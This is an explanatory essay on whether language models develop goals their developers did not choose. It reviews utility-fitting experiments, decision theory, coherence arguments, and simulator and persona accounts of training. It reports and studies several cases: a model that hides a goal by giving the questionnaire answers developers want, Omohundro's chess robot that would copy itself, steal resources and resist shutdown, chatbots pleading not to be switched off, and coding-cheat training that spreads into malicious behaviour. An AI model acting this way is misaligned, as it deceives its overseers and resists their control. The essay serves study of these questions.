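# Whether pretrained AI models develop coherent goals their designers did not choose, and how that could be measured

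## What would it mean for a model to have a goal nobody gave it?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its developers adjust billions of numerical parameters until its output scores well on a training criterion, rather than writing rules for its behaviour, and they learn much of what the finished model does only by testing it. An *unchosen objective* is a preference or goal that the finished model has but that its developers neither specified nor aimed for.

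Researchers speculated about such goals for years, but the current debate dates from 2025, when Mazeika, Yin and colleagues published *Utility Engineering*. They asked chat models to choose between pairs of outcomes and found that a single set of scores for the outcomes, called a utility function, predicted most of the larger models' choices. Some of the preferences behind those scores look like ones no developer would have chosen, such as valuing people of some nationalities above others, an example given in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026). Whether these findings show that a model has a goal depends on what "preference", "utility" and "goal" mean, and the first two mean less than one might expect.

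### Base models and assistants

In pretraining, the first of two broad phases of training, the network is given the opening of a document (a news article, some code, a forum thread) and learns to predict what comes next. A network that has only been pretrained is called a *base model*. It has not been trained for a particular job, such as answering questions. Given a question, it may answer it or write more questions like it, because the documents it learned from contain both.

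*Post-training* is the later training that turns the base model into an assistant or an agent. Developers train it further on sample conversations, collect ratings of its answers from people or other models, and apply reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that the network learns during pretraining to simulate many characters, or *personas*, and that post-training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. If this is right, "the model's goal" is ambiguous, because a preference might belong to the Assistant and disappear when the same network writes as another character.

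Most of the "pretrained models" in this literature have also gone through post-training. The models that Mazeika and colleagues list for their main experiments are all chat or instruction-following versions, and so are the seven that Zhou and Ackerman tested. Their results reflect pretraining and post-training together, so no one can tell from them which phase produced a given preference.

### Preference and utility

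The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) roughly defines preferring one option to another as considering it more desirable or more choice-worthy. Decision theorists usually start by imposing two conditions on an agent's preferences. *Completeness* requires that for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. *Transitivity* requires that an agent who finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, also finds C at least as good as A. The classic argument for transitivity, known as the "money pump", is that an agent with cyclic preferences will accept a series of trades that leaves it where it began, minus some money. Mazeika and colleagues call preferences that meet both conditions *coherent*.

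Coherent preferences rank a finite set of options from worst to best, with ties allowed. Anyone can then assign numbers to the options so that the preferred one always has the higher number. This assignment is called an *ordinal* utility function. Only the order of the numbers matters, so scores of 1, 2 and 3 represent a ranking as well as 1, 2 and 900 do.

Completeness is somewhat suspect here because it holds automatically if "preference" just means choice and the agent has to choose, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. A *forced choice* prompt creates this situation by making the model pick one of two options. A model with no view about kayaks and carbon taxes will still print "A" or "B". This is one reason experimenters repeat each question and swap the order of the options, because a model that always prints "A", whichever outcome it labels, has shown no preference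 between the outcomes.

An ordinal scale, which only ranks outcomes, is not enough to evaluate gambles. A coin toss between outcomes scored 2 and 4 averages 3, which is better than the 2.5 average of a toss between outcomes scored 0 and 5. Changing the 5 to a 10 leaves the ranking of the four outcomes the same, but the second toss now averages 5 and becomes the better one. To evaluate gambles, an agent needs a *cardinal* utility function, which also records how far apart the outcomes are.

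The standard way to measure those distances uses gambles themselves, which decision theorists call lotteries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with three holidays. Someone likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. How much better than Amsterdam is Bangkok? Offer a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with Cardiff and Amsterdam as prizes, and vary the odds until the traveller is indifferent. Suppose that happens at a 3/4 chance of Cardiff. Set Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, and Bangkok must sit at

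1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4.

That sum of each prize's utility times its probability is the lottery's *expected utility*. If the traveller had been indifferent at a 1/20 chance of Cardiff, Bangkok's utility would have been 0.05, barely above Amsterdam's. The values of the end points are arbitrary. If Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5, Bangkok is 4, which is still three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff.

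### What the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem delivers

The holiday calculation assumes that the traveller values a lottery at its expected utility. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed which preferences justify that assumption. Their theorem covers preferences over lotteries, including lotteries whose prizes are other lotteries, and requires those preferences to be complete, transitive, continuous and independent. *Continuity* means that if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. This rules out an outcome so bad that even the smallest chance of it is never worth taking. *Independence* means that if B is at least as good as A, replacing A with B in a larger gamble, and changing nothing else, never makes the gamble worse.

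An agent meets all four conditions if and only if it ranks all lotteries by the expected value of a single utility function over outcomes. Choosing a zero and a unit makes the function unique.

The theorem applies however the agent arrives at its choices, even if it calculates nothing, stores no table of values and has no wish to maximise anything. It also doesn't restrict what the agent values, so an agent that ranks outcomes only by the number of paperclips in them can meet its conditions. Many people don't meet them. In a well-known puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais, one option pays $2,400 whichever of a hundred tickets is drawn. The other is a gamble that pays nothing on one ticket, $2,500 on 33 and $2,400 on the remaining 66. Many people choose the sure $2,400, but when the prize on those 66 tickets is cut to zero in both options, many of the same people switch to the gamble. Both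 options changed in the same way, so the switch violates independence. These people plainly have goals, and a model that violates independence might have them too. Experimenters therefore test for the *expected utility property*, valuing a gamble at the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities, separately from whether a model ranks outcomes consistently.

### Describing a utility function and finding one

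An agent that satisfies the theorem "can be represented as" maximising expected utility. Philosophers of economics have long argued about what that phrase implies. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, distinguish two views. Behaviourists think utilities only re-describe patterns in what people choose, while mentalists think they stand for real states that produce the choices and, like electrons, can't be observed directly. Dietrich and List defend mentalism. Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, agrees when the aim is to describe how agents behave, but holds that theorists need the behaviourist reading when the aim is to advise agents. Thoma (2021), in *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory*, sides with the behaviourists even for everyday psychological explanation.

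The same disagreement appears in research on language models. In a footnote to *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) say that by "preferences" they mean only that a model behaves *as if* preference orderings generated its choices, and that they make no claim about mechanism. Mazeika and colleagues make the much stronger claim that AIs are "acquiring their own goals and values".

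The difference matters for safety. An as-if description summarises the choices it was fitted to, so it may fail on a new kind of question. If an internal state causes the choices, it should keep operating in untested situations, and an engineer could in principle find and alter it. Behavioural evidence can support the claim that such a state exists, much as archaeologists use pots to learn how people lived, a comparison Dietrich and List make. But inferring a cause from a model's choices takes more than finding a utility function that fits them.

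It is easy to find an objective that fits a system's behaviour, as Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) show with a bottle cap in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. A bottle cap keeps water in, so one can describe it as optimising for that. One can even write down an objective it satisfies perfectly, which scores 1 for doing whatever a bottle cap does and 0 for anything else. They call the objective that a system's behaviour appears to optimise its *behavioral objective*, and they allow that bricks have one. They contrast this with an objective that a system represents internally and uses to search among possible outputs or plans, which some neural networks might have but bottle caps do not. Hubinger and colleagues assume that this kind of internal search leads to coherent objectives, though they acknowledge in a footnote that search may be neither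 necessary nor sufficient for them.

### Four claims

Much of the confusion about models' values comes from running together four claims, which go from weak to strong:

1. The model answers consistently.
2. One utility function fits its answers.
3. The fitted preferences affect its behaviour.
4. The model pursues a goal across situations.

Suppose a researcher asks a model which clinic a donor should fund, one in Kenya, one in Peru or one in Nepal. The researcher asks about each pair twenty times, swapping the order of the options, and the model always picks Kenya over Peru, Peru over Nepal, and Nepal over Kenya. Its answers are perfectly consistent across repetitions, but no utility function fits them, because Kenya's utility would have to be higher than Peru's, Peru's higher than Nepal's, and Nepal's higher than Kenya's. Real models also produce cycles, though less cleanly. Chawla and colleagues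 asked GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight model, whom a runaway car should hit. It tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

If the model instead picks Kenya over Nepal, the cycle disappears, and scores of 3, 2 and 1 fit every answer. These are all *stated preferences*, choices that have no consequences. To test whether they affect the model's work, a researcher can ask it to write an essay for a competition, telling it in one version that the sponsor will fund the Kenyan clinic if the essay wins, and in another that the sponsor will fund the Nepalese one. The two essays may well be equally good, in which case the utility function describes the model's answers to a questionnaire but has no detectable effect on its work. Zhou and Ackerman ran essentially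 this experiment on seven models and four kinds of writing. Judges who could not see the incentive picked the version written for the favoured outcome 51.2 percent of the time, where chance is 50. The models were able to do better, since when a prompt urged them to try hard, judges picked the resulting version 76.8 percent of the time.

A preference could also show in things other than writing quality. If users ask the model where to donate and it recommends Kenya more often than Peru or Nepal, the fitted preference predicts something the model does outside the questionnaire. Zhou and Ackerman cite earlier work by Slama and colleagues, who found that donation advice followed models' preferences but that effects on task performance were mixed or absent. Even so, favouring Kenya in advice is a bias, and a model pursuing a goal would do more. Given control of a budget, it would shift money towards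 a Kenyan clinic, and if a user blocked the transfer, it would look for another way. It would give up other things it ranks highly to achieve that end, and it would do all this in settings that otherwise have little in common.

The claims run from weaker to stronger evidence of a goal, but a system could meet the strongest without meeting all the others. A model that pursued a goal and had some reason to hide it might answer forced choices as its developers would like, and a utility function fitted to those answers would describe the preferences it pretended to have. A questionnaire that finds no unintended goal is therefore weaker reassurance than it looks.

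### Two meanings of convergence

Mazeika and colleagues report that model preferences become more coherent and "converge" with scale. People use the word convergence for both findings. *Rising coherence* means that a larger model's preferences contradict each other less, so a utility function fits them better. *Cross-model convergence* means that different models come to have the same preferences.

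Coherence within a model doesn't imply agreement between models, or vice versa. If one model ranks Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff in that order and another ranks them in reverse, both are coherent, but they disagree about every pair. Two models could also agree about every pair but have no utility function, if each prefers Amsterdam to Bangkok, Bangkok to Cardiff, and Cardiff to Amsterdam. Rising coherence bears on whether a model has anything goal-like at all, while agreement between models is a clue to where their preferences came from. Mazeika and colleagues favour overlapping training data as the explanation.

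Utilities have no common unit across agents, which limits comparisons between models. Two travellers can both rank Cardiff first and place Bangkok 3/4 of the way up their utility scales, even if one would love to visit Cardiff and the other only dislikes it less than the alternatives. Researchers can test whether two models rank outcomes in the same order and with the same relative spacing, but they cannot tell from the fitted utilities whether one model cares more than another. The prompts used by Mazeika and colleagues also leave each model to assume its own background facts, so a model that believes cancer is already cured may put a low value on the news that it has been.

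### What "nobody gave it" rules out

The definition excludes goals that come from instructions. If a user asks an agent to book a flight, that goal doesn't count, however hard the agent works at it. The definition also excludes traits that developers train in on purpose. It includes by-products, even by-products of something the developers chose, because it depends on what they aimed for.

Hubinger and colleagues give a simple example of a by-product. Designers reward an agent for reaching doors in a maze, and every door in training is red. The agent may learn to seek doors or to seek red things, and the designers can't tell which from the training scores because both goals lead to the same behavior there. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the agent may walk competently to the red objects, which the designers never asked it to do.

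Everyone knows what the designers wanted in the maze, but outsiders mostly don't know what the developers of a commercial language model wanted. Developers use *character training*, post-training that deliberately shapes an assistant's traits, values and manner. According to the RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training*, it was still largely unexplored in the public literature as of mid-2026. Even a developer's own account can leave the origin of a trait unclear. In its post for general readers on the *persona selection model*, Anthropic wrote that it trains its assistant Claude to respond warmly and to have good character, but also that human-like behaviour "appears to be the default" and that it would not know how to avoid it. A warm manner could therefore be something Anthropic chose, something it would have got anyway, or some of each.

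Many people might also have contributed a preference without meaning to. Chawla and colleagues point to the millions of people who wrote the pretraining text, whose values conflict, and to the many annotators whose ratings feed post-training. One could look for a preference's source by comparing a base model with the assistant made from it. A preference already present in the base model did not originate in post-training, though the developers may have noticed it and been content to keep it. A preference that appears only in the assistant could be a design decision or a side effect of one, and telling which would require the developers' training records. For instance, the larger models that Mazeika and colleagues tested were averse to coercive power, an aversion that safety training might aim to produce. Outsiders can more confidently call a preference unintended if no developer would plausibly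 want it, as with placing a lower value on lives from some countries, but they are still guessing at the developers' intentions.

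## Must a capable system act as if it maximised a utility function?

Years before anyone fitted a utility function to a language model's answers, some researchers argued on theoretical grounds that any sufficiently capable AI would come to act as if it had one, whatever its designers intended. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that self-improving systems will clarify their goals, represent them as utility functions and try to act like the rational agents of economics, unless someone deliberately counteracts the tendency. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, argued for utility functions at greater length, with worked examples. If they are right, capability alone brings a system much closer to having a goal, even if nobody gave it one.

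This is the coherence argument, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. Unless an agent acts as if it maximised expected utility, a series of choices exists, each acceptable to the agent, that together leave it with a sure loss.
2. Sufficiently capable AI systems will not accept sure losses.
3. So sufficiently capable AI systems will act as if they maximised expected utility.
4. Systems that act this way pursue goals in the world, which leads them to gather resources and resist shutdown.
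5. So sufficiently capable AI systems will do those things too.

In this debate, "coherent" usually means meeting all four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, which cover choices between gambles as well as completeness and transitivity. To illustrate where the argument leads, Omohundro (2009) predicted in a short talk (transcript in *AGI-08 Talk*) that a powerful enough chess robot would copy itself onto other machines, steal resources and try to stop anyone unplugging it, because it could not play chess once unplugged. Lines 3 and 5 of the argument follow from the others. Critics have attacked lines 1, 2 and 4, and all three have problems.

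### Paying to go round in circles

Suppose an agent prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C, and will pay 1 coin for each swap to something it prefers. It starts with A and 10 coins. A trader gives it B in exchange for A and a coin, then C for B and a coin, then A for C and a coin. The agent now has A again but only 7 coins, and it will accept the same three offers again. This is called a money pump. No utility function fits this agent's preferences, or any others that form a cycle.

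Circular preferences can waste resources even without the trader. Omohundro describes someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and so keeps driving between them, wasting time and energy.

A utility function also represents how much an agent values each outcome, and inconsistent valuations can cause losses too. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then 1 orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange, a loss of 3 apples, because she valued an orange at 4 apples when buying and at only 2 or 3 when selling. If she had used any single exchange rate, she would have refused at least one of those trades.

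A *Dutch book* does the same to an agent's beliefs. It is a set of bets, each of which looks acceptable, that together guarantee a loss. Yudkowsky imagines someone who gives a coin a 60 percent chance of landing heads and a 70 percent chance of landing tails. Offer this person 0.8 apples if it lands heads and 0.8 if it lands tails, for the price of 1 apple. By their reckoning the bet is worth

0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples,

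so they take it, and lose a fifth of an apple however the coin lands. Someone whose probabilities add up to less than 1 makes the opposite mistake and turns down free apples.

Yudkowsky then applies the method to a version of the Allais puzzle. Most people prefer a sure $1 million to a 90 percent chance of $5 million, but they prefer a 45 percent chance of $5 million to a 50 percent chance of $1 million. If winning nothing has utility 0, the first choice requires that u($1m) > 0.9 × u($5m). The second requires that 0.5 × u($1m) < 0.45 × u($5m), and doubling both sides gives u($1m) < 0.9 × u($5m), which contradicts the first.

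A switch with two positions, A and B, can turn this into a loss. A coin will be tossed, and the player gets nothing if it lands heads. If it lands tails, A pays $1 million for certain and B pays $5 million with 90 percent probability. The switch starts at A. Before the toss, the player is choosing between a 50 percent chance of $1 million and a 45 percent chance of $5 million, and pays a penny to move the switch to B. If the coin lands tails, the choice is between a certain $1 million and a 90 percent chance of $5 million, so the player pays another penny to move the switch back to A. Leaving the switch alone would have saved the player two cents on tails and one cent on heads.

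### Does avoiding sure losses require a utility function?

These examples show that particular inconsistencies can leave an agent worse off. Line 1 makes a much more general claim, about every agent that doesn't act as if it maximised expected utility. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* describes a class of theorems of roughly this form, and Yudkowsky writes of "a large family" of them. He notes, though, that his own demonstrations are only intuitive arguments that such a theorem ought to exist.

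The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that no theorem shows an agent must act as if it maximised expected utility to avoid dominated strategies, which are strategies that some alternative beats in at least one situation and matches in all the others. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem shows that an agent whose preferences meet four conditions can be described as maximising expected utility, but it doesn't show that an agent loses anything by violating them. Dutch book arguments constrain an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. Yudkowsky thinks the real argument for expected utility is Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, which does concern dominated strategies, but that theorem applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive.

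So the argument needs some other reason to expect completeness, and Thornley thinks there isn't a good one. An agent may lack a preference between two things because it is indifferent or because it can't rank them. Slightly improving one of them shows which is the case. Someone indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will take whichever pot gains an eleventh, but someone torn between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may stay torn if a dollar is added to the egg. Thornley calls this second kind of missing preference a *preferential gap*. An agent with such a gap has incomplete preferences, and no single utility function represents them.

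A money pump might exploit these agents. Let A be the egg, A-minus the same egg with a one-dollar fee, and B the album. The agent prefers A to A-minus but can't rank B against either. It starts with A. If someone offers B in exchange, the agent might accept, because it doesn't prefer A to B. If someone then offers A-minus for B, it might accept again. It would then have A-minus when it could have kept A.

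But it doesn't have to accept. Unlike an agent with cyclic preferences, which can escape the pump only by going against one of them, this agent can refuse either swap without going against any preference. Thornley proposes that it never take an option worse than one it has already turned down. Having given up A, it would refuse A-minus and keep B.

An agent that can see its choices in advance never has to act against its preferences to follow the rule. Suppose it has turned down A and must now choose between D and E. The rule forbids D because D is worse than A, so the agent would have to take something it likes less only if E were worse than D. But then E would also be worse than A, and an agent that knew it would face this choice would have kept A. An agent that can't see ahead may still lose out, but Thornley blames its ignorance for that, and the same would be true of an agent with complete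 preferences.

(A simpler rule, never swapping except for something strictly better, also stops the pump but has a cost. Offer an agent with this rule B for A, and then a slightly improved A for B, and it will refuse B and never get the improvement.)

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, who wrote a book on money pumps, thinks rational agents should consider only the options still open to them, so once A is no longer available, it can't be a reason to refuse A-minus. Thornley replies that the coherence argument is a prediction about what AI systems will do, and a system could let its past choices guide later ones whether or not that is ideally rational. That seems right for the purpose of prediction, since the system needs only a record of what it has turned down. Over time, though, the rule makes such an agent look more like a utility maximiser, because after giving up A for B it has to treat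 B as better than A-minus. Thornley concedes this, but thinks the process might take a very long time or never finish.

Bales argues in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023) that continuity is also a weak point. Unlike Thornley, Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness does work when the aim is just to model behaviour. An agent that regards some outcome as infinitely bad will pay a penny to avoid a 10 percent chance of it, and will pay the same to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance. The agent gets something it wants for its penny, so it hasn't suffered a sure loss, even if the trade seems foolish. Bales points out that theorists can drop continuity and still model such agents mathematically, though a model with fewer conditions rules out less behaviour.

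### Would capable systems avoid sure losses?

Bales thinks line 2 has some force, because developers put enormous effort into making their systems competent and keep the better ones, and it is incompetent to give things up for nothing. But he doubts that this would remove every possible sure loss, because immunity is less valuable than it seems and takes more to achieve.

An agent with cyclic preferences about a rare mineral loses nothing unless someone who has the mineral and knows about the cycle wants to exploit it. Most real exploitation doesn't depend on cycles. Swindlers lie, armies threaten, and investors profit from knowing more than the people they trade with. These methods work just as well on an agent whose preferences satisfy every condition.

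Making a system's preferences consistent takes time that could be spent teaching it about, say, the stock market. Exact expected-utility maximisation is also computationally intractable for an agent with a detailed picture of the world. And a system that designs its own successor might have reason not to make the successor consistent. Suppose the system prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, but its consistent successor prefers A to C. The successor will pay to get A instead of C, even though the original system prefers C.

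Bales also notes that institutions can succeed despite inconsistent preferences. Suppose a company board of three decides by majority vote. Alice ranks the options Z, X, Y; Bob ranks them X, Y, Z; and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. Each director's preferences are transitive, but the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, each by two votes to one. Companies run by such boards survive in highly competitive markets. Bales offers this only as suggestive evidence, and a board would presumably notice if it kept paying to reverse the same decision.

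Yudkowsky anticipates part of this. He accepts that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, but argues that if a machine much cleverer than us goes in circles because avoiding them is too hard to compute, we probably won't spot the circles either, so it will look coherent to us. Omohundro expects more than this, because a system examining its own design could look for all its weaknesses, while competitors and natural selection only act on those they currently exploit. He adds that the system would fix these weaknesses only if doing so didn't take too many resources. Bales isn't sure that AI systems will redesign themselves in this way. He still thinks development will push them towards approximating agents immune to sure losses, mostly in situations they often meet and most of all where somebody is likely to take advantage.

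### The robot that only twitches

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2018 that even if line 3 were true, we could learn nothing from it about how a system behaves. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) sets out his reasoning before replying to it.

Picture a robot that does nothing but twitch, because someone has wired a random number generator to its motors. Let *h* be the entire history of the world so far and *a* the robot's next movement. Now define a utility function as follows:

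U(*h*, *a*) = 1 if *a* is the movement the robot in fact makes after *h*, and 0 otherwise.

The robot scores 1 at every step, the highest possible score, so it maximises U perfectly, much as Hubinger and colleagues' bottle cap satisfied an objective written to fit it. A utility function like U can be constructed for any behaviour, so learning that a system maximises some utility function does not rule out any behaviour. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, though critical of Shah, accepts that the argument is technically sound.

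The same trick can make sense of an agent caught in a money pump. Bales describes an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get an apple back. The agent may have wanted a banana at first, then a carrot, then an apple. Grace notes that people often have preferences of this kind. A traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home ends up where she started with less money, but she hasn't been exploited.

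The excuse is possible because the utility function ranges over *histories*, which are whole sequences of events, including the agent's own actions. If it ranged only over *world states*, which describe how things are at one moment, how the agent reached a state couldn't affect the utility of that state. For an agent that wants coins, ending with A and 7 coins would then be worse than ending with A and 10, so the circular trades would be a mistake.

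Line 4 therefore needs a restriction on what the utility function can depend on, and none of the theorems supplies one. The obvious choice is to let it depend only on world states, but that leaves out much of what agents might care about, such as keeping promises or never being the first to cheat in a repeated game. Yudkowsky's examples assume what the agent wants. In one, a hospital administrator called Robert cares only about saving as many lives as possible. If he spends $1 million on a liver transplant that saves one life and turns down $10,000 of hygiene training that would save a hundred, he could save more lives by moving the money. To avoid this, he must act as if he put a consistent price on a life. Yudkowsky says explicitly that logic doesn't require Robert to want to save lives.

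Shah also makes the point by imagining a world without chance, where the AI could predict everything perfectly. The conditions about gambles would apply to almost nothing in that world, so the theorem would establish little more than a transitive ranking. An AI with bad goals would presumably be as dangerous there as in our world, and it is hard to believe that the danger follows from transitivity.

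He disputes the claim that intelligence plus mathematics is enough to give a system goals. He thinks people may well build goal-directed AI, but that anyone who predicts it needs to give a further reason.

### Pressure instead of proof

Grace accepts that any behaviour could be coherent but thinks coherence still matters, because it can make some kinds of behaviour more likely without ruling any out. She also argues that coherence depends on the preferences and beliefs a system actually has, so an observer can't make a system coherent by inventing a utility function for it. If those preferences and beliefs conflict, there is an incentive to change them, even when an observer could describe the behaviour as coherent.

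She imagines an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for less than the original $5 bought. Perhaps the program's goal was to make that sequence of purchases. But if its internal mechanisms favour gym access, better access and saving money, and only the weight given to each changes between purchases, the program is failing by its own standards.

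Grace sees three ways this could lead to change. The agent might revise its own preferences, its makers might fix or replace it, or more coherent rivals might outcompete it. When only the developers change a language model's parameters, the pressure would have to come mainly from training and from customers choosing between products.

She guesses that such changes usually make a system more goal-directed. An agent that values a red ball at anywhere between ten and fifteen blue balls will more likely settle on twelve than start valuing one particular sequence of twitches. It would then want much the same things as before and waste less in pursuing them. Similarly, a company that replaced its chief executive every week, each with a different strategy, would achieve more by keeping any one of those executives.

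Grace says she doesn't know how strong the pressure is. Humans still make the inconsistent Allais choices after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* also points out that some possible systems would not be under this pressure, because they have no preferences of the relevant kind. It is difficult to say what counts as an internal preference. Grace suggests in a footnote that it may depend on whether something tends to produce actions that favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. That is close to defining preferences by behaviour again, the approach that made Shah's construction possible.

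Even so, her argument is the strongest part of the case if it is taken only as an explanation of how a system that already has some goals might come to pursue them more consistently. Shah has accepted that much. The argument doesn't explain why an intelligent system would have goals to begin with.

### Do training and competition favour preferences over world states?

Defenders of the argument can drop the theorems and claim instead that agents with preferences over world states are easier to train and more competitive. Reinforcement learning often scores results, such as whether the code passed its tests, and an agent that keeps returning to where it started gets a low score even if it prefers to behave that way. Judging actions is often slower than judging results. A trading firm knows its profit every evening but may wait years for a court to decide whether a trade was legal. If AI systems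 come to build their successors, they might discard any restriction that gets in the way of results.

This is a better argument than the one from money pumps, but it leaves designers with options. Take a trading agent, T, that cares only about profit. Define a second agent that gets a utility of 1 for doing what T would do when that is legal, or for making no trade when it isn't, and 0 for anything else. This agent also maximises a utility function, and it makes every legal trade that T would make in the same position. A developer could train T first and then train another model to imitate it within the law. This would cost roughly twice as much as a single training run, which is expensive but possible. However, a sufficiently dangerous T could do harm before anyone had copied it.

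An agent's goals can also concern only a small part of the world. Chess programs choose only among legal moves, and they play far better than any human without trying to seize more computers, though Omohundro's robot might lead one to expect otherwise. But a chess program has no information about anything beyond the board, whereas a system with a general understanding of the world could at least notice that more computers would help.

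Commercial incentives can encourage or discourage building agents that respect limits. A company that gives an agent access to its accounts wants one that respects limits, because an agent that pursues results without restraint could ruin the company with one misjudgement. This incentive weakens as people hand over broader tasks, or if competing developers decide the extra training isn't worth paying for. No one has a reliable way to check that a restriction would still hold as a model became more capable. The remaining disagreement is about costs and incentives, which theorems about rational choice cannot settle.

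### What the argument predicts

The weaker form of the coherence argument implies that more capable models will accept fewer sure losses. An experimenter could test this by giving a model a budget and a series of real swaps, then counting how often it pays to end up with what it had at the start. On Bales's account, the improvement should appear first in situations that resemble training and where mistakes have serious consequences. A very capable model that kept losing coins in an ordinary trading task would be strong evidence against the argument, while cyclic preferences among strange hypothetical outcomes would be much weaker evidence. Capable models should also make the Allais choices consistently, whichever way they go.

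Revealing a preferential gap takes a sequence of choices rather than a single forced choice. Suppose a model chooses A over B, then agrees to swap A for B, and then refuses to swap B for A plus a dollar. If it were indifferent between A and B, it should have accepted the last swap to gain the dollar. Repeated refusals, beyond what random variation would explain, would suggest incomplete preferences. If capable models showed such gaps and still never ended up with A-minus, Thornley's alternative would be more than a theoretical possibility.

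Grace's version predicts that if a model detects that its conflicting preferences have prevented an outcome it prefers, and it can revise them, it will make them more consistent while keeping them close to the original ones. If the model instead adopted whichever ranking the experimenter had mentioned last, there would be little evidence that it had preferences of its own.

An experimenter could test whether a model cares about world states or histories by holding the final result fixed and varying the route, for example by letting the model reach the same outcome honestly or by lying. A model that cared only about the result would be indifferent between the two. If the model accepted a worse result to avoid lying, its preferences would extend to its own actions, and predictions that assume it cares only about outcomes would not apply to it.

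## What kind of objective would training produce?

If capability alone doesn't give a language model goals, any goals it has must come from its training, which has two parts. Pretraining scores the model's predictions of existing text, while reinforcement learning scores the results of its actions. Much of the disagreement about unchosen objectives is over how much each part shapes the finished model, and whether a network trained towards one objective ends up with that objective, a different one or none.

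### What the next-token loss scores

At every point in a document, the network assigns a probability to each token that could come next. Its loss at that point is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it assigned to the actual next token. In the sentence "The capital of France is Paris", the loss on "Paris" is 0.11 if the network assigned it a probability of 0.9, and 0.69 if it assigned 0.5 (using natural logarithms). Pretraining adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the average loss over trillions of tokens.

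This score penalises biased predictions. If a sentence ends in "tea" 70 percent of the time and "coffee" 30 percent, a network that predicts exactly those frequencies has an average loss of 0.61, while one that gives "tea" a probability of 90 percent has an average loss of 0.76. If something in the network biased its predictions towards "tea", training would correct it, at least on text similar to its training data.

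The score also doesn't depend on what a prediction causes. The document already exists, so the network's prediction for the tenth word can't change the eleventh. A prediction that a bank will fail might come true because customers read it and withdraw their money, but nobody reads the predictions made in pretraining. The network can do calculations at one word that help it predict a later word, but it can't change the text to make the later word easier to predict.

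A good predictor could still contain something like a goal. An angry letter or the record of a chess game is easier to continue if you know what the writer or player is trying to achieve. A network that predicts human text well therefore probably represents many goals, most of them incompatible with each other.

### Many characters and no goal of their own

In the 2022 essay *Simulators*, the pseudonymous researcher janus argued that a base model simulates how a text would continue, and that the characters in the text are its *simulacra*. The model is to its characters roughly what the laws of physics are to a chess player, in that physics governs every move but only the player wants to win. A predictor can simulate characters with any aim and any level of skill, so janus thought that older categories such as "agent" and "tool" described it badly.

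Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds took a similar view of chatbots in *Role play with large language models* (2023), using the game of twenty questions as an illustration. A human player picks an object and sticks to it. When a chatbot is asked to reveal the object it has supposedly picked, it names something that fits its earlier answers. If the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits just as well, which suggests that it never settled on one. They think characters work the same way, with many remaining possible until the conversation narrows them down. On this view, a chatbot that pleads not to be switched off is playing a character who would plead, and such characters are common in fiction. This doesn't entirely reassure them, because a chatbot with access to email can do real harm while playing a part.

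An observer could still write down a utility function that a base model maximises, as Shah did for the twitching robot. In *Implied "utilities" of simulators are broad, dense, and shallow* (2023), the blogger porby argues that pretraining rules out far more possible goals than training an agent to play a long game. The agent may receive one score at the end, and many different goals could lead it to win, whereas pretraining scores every token immediately against a known answer. Porby argues that this immediate scoring also does little to encourage acting now for the sake of a later result. A network could in principle contain an objective that affects its output only on unfamiliar inputs, but porby doubts that training would build one, because each step towards it would also have to help with prediction.

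### Post-training picks a character

In the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues, post-training selects one of these characters. This would explain why people who use a commercial assistant meet much the same character every time. One can think of the selection as Bayesian updating, in which each training example raises the probability of the characters most likely to have produced it.

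This helps to explain an odd result that Anthropic discusses in its post on the idea. Training a model to cheat on coding tasks can make it behave badly on prompts that have nothing to do with code. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 percent of the characters a network might play are malicious and cheat 80 percent of the time, while the rest cheat 4 percent of the time. After one example of cheating, the probability that the character is malicious rises to

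0.05 × 0.8 / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.04) ≈ 51 percent,

and a malicious character has other bad habits besides cheating. But if the prompt had asked for a cheat, an obliging character would have supplied one too, so the example would have been no evidence of malice. Asking for the cheating outright during training does reduce the wider bad behaviour.

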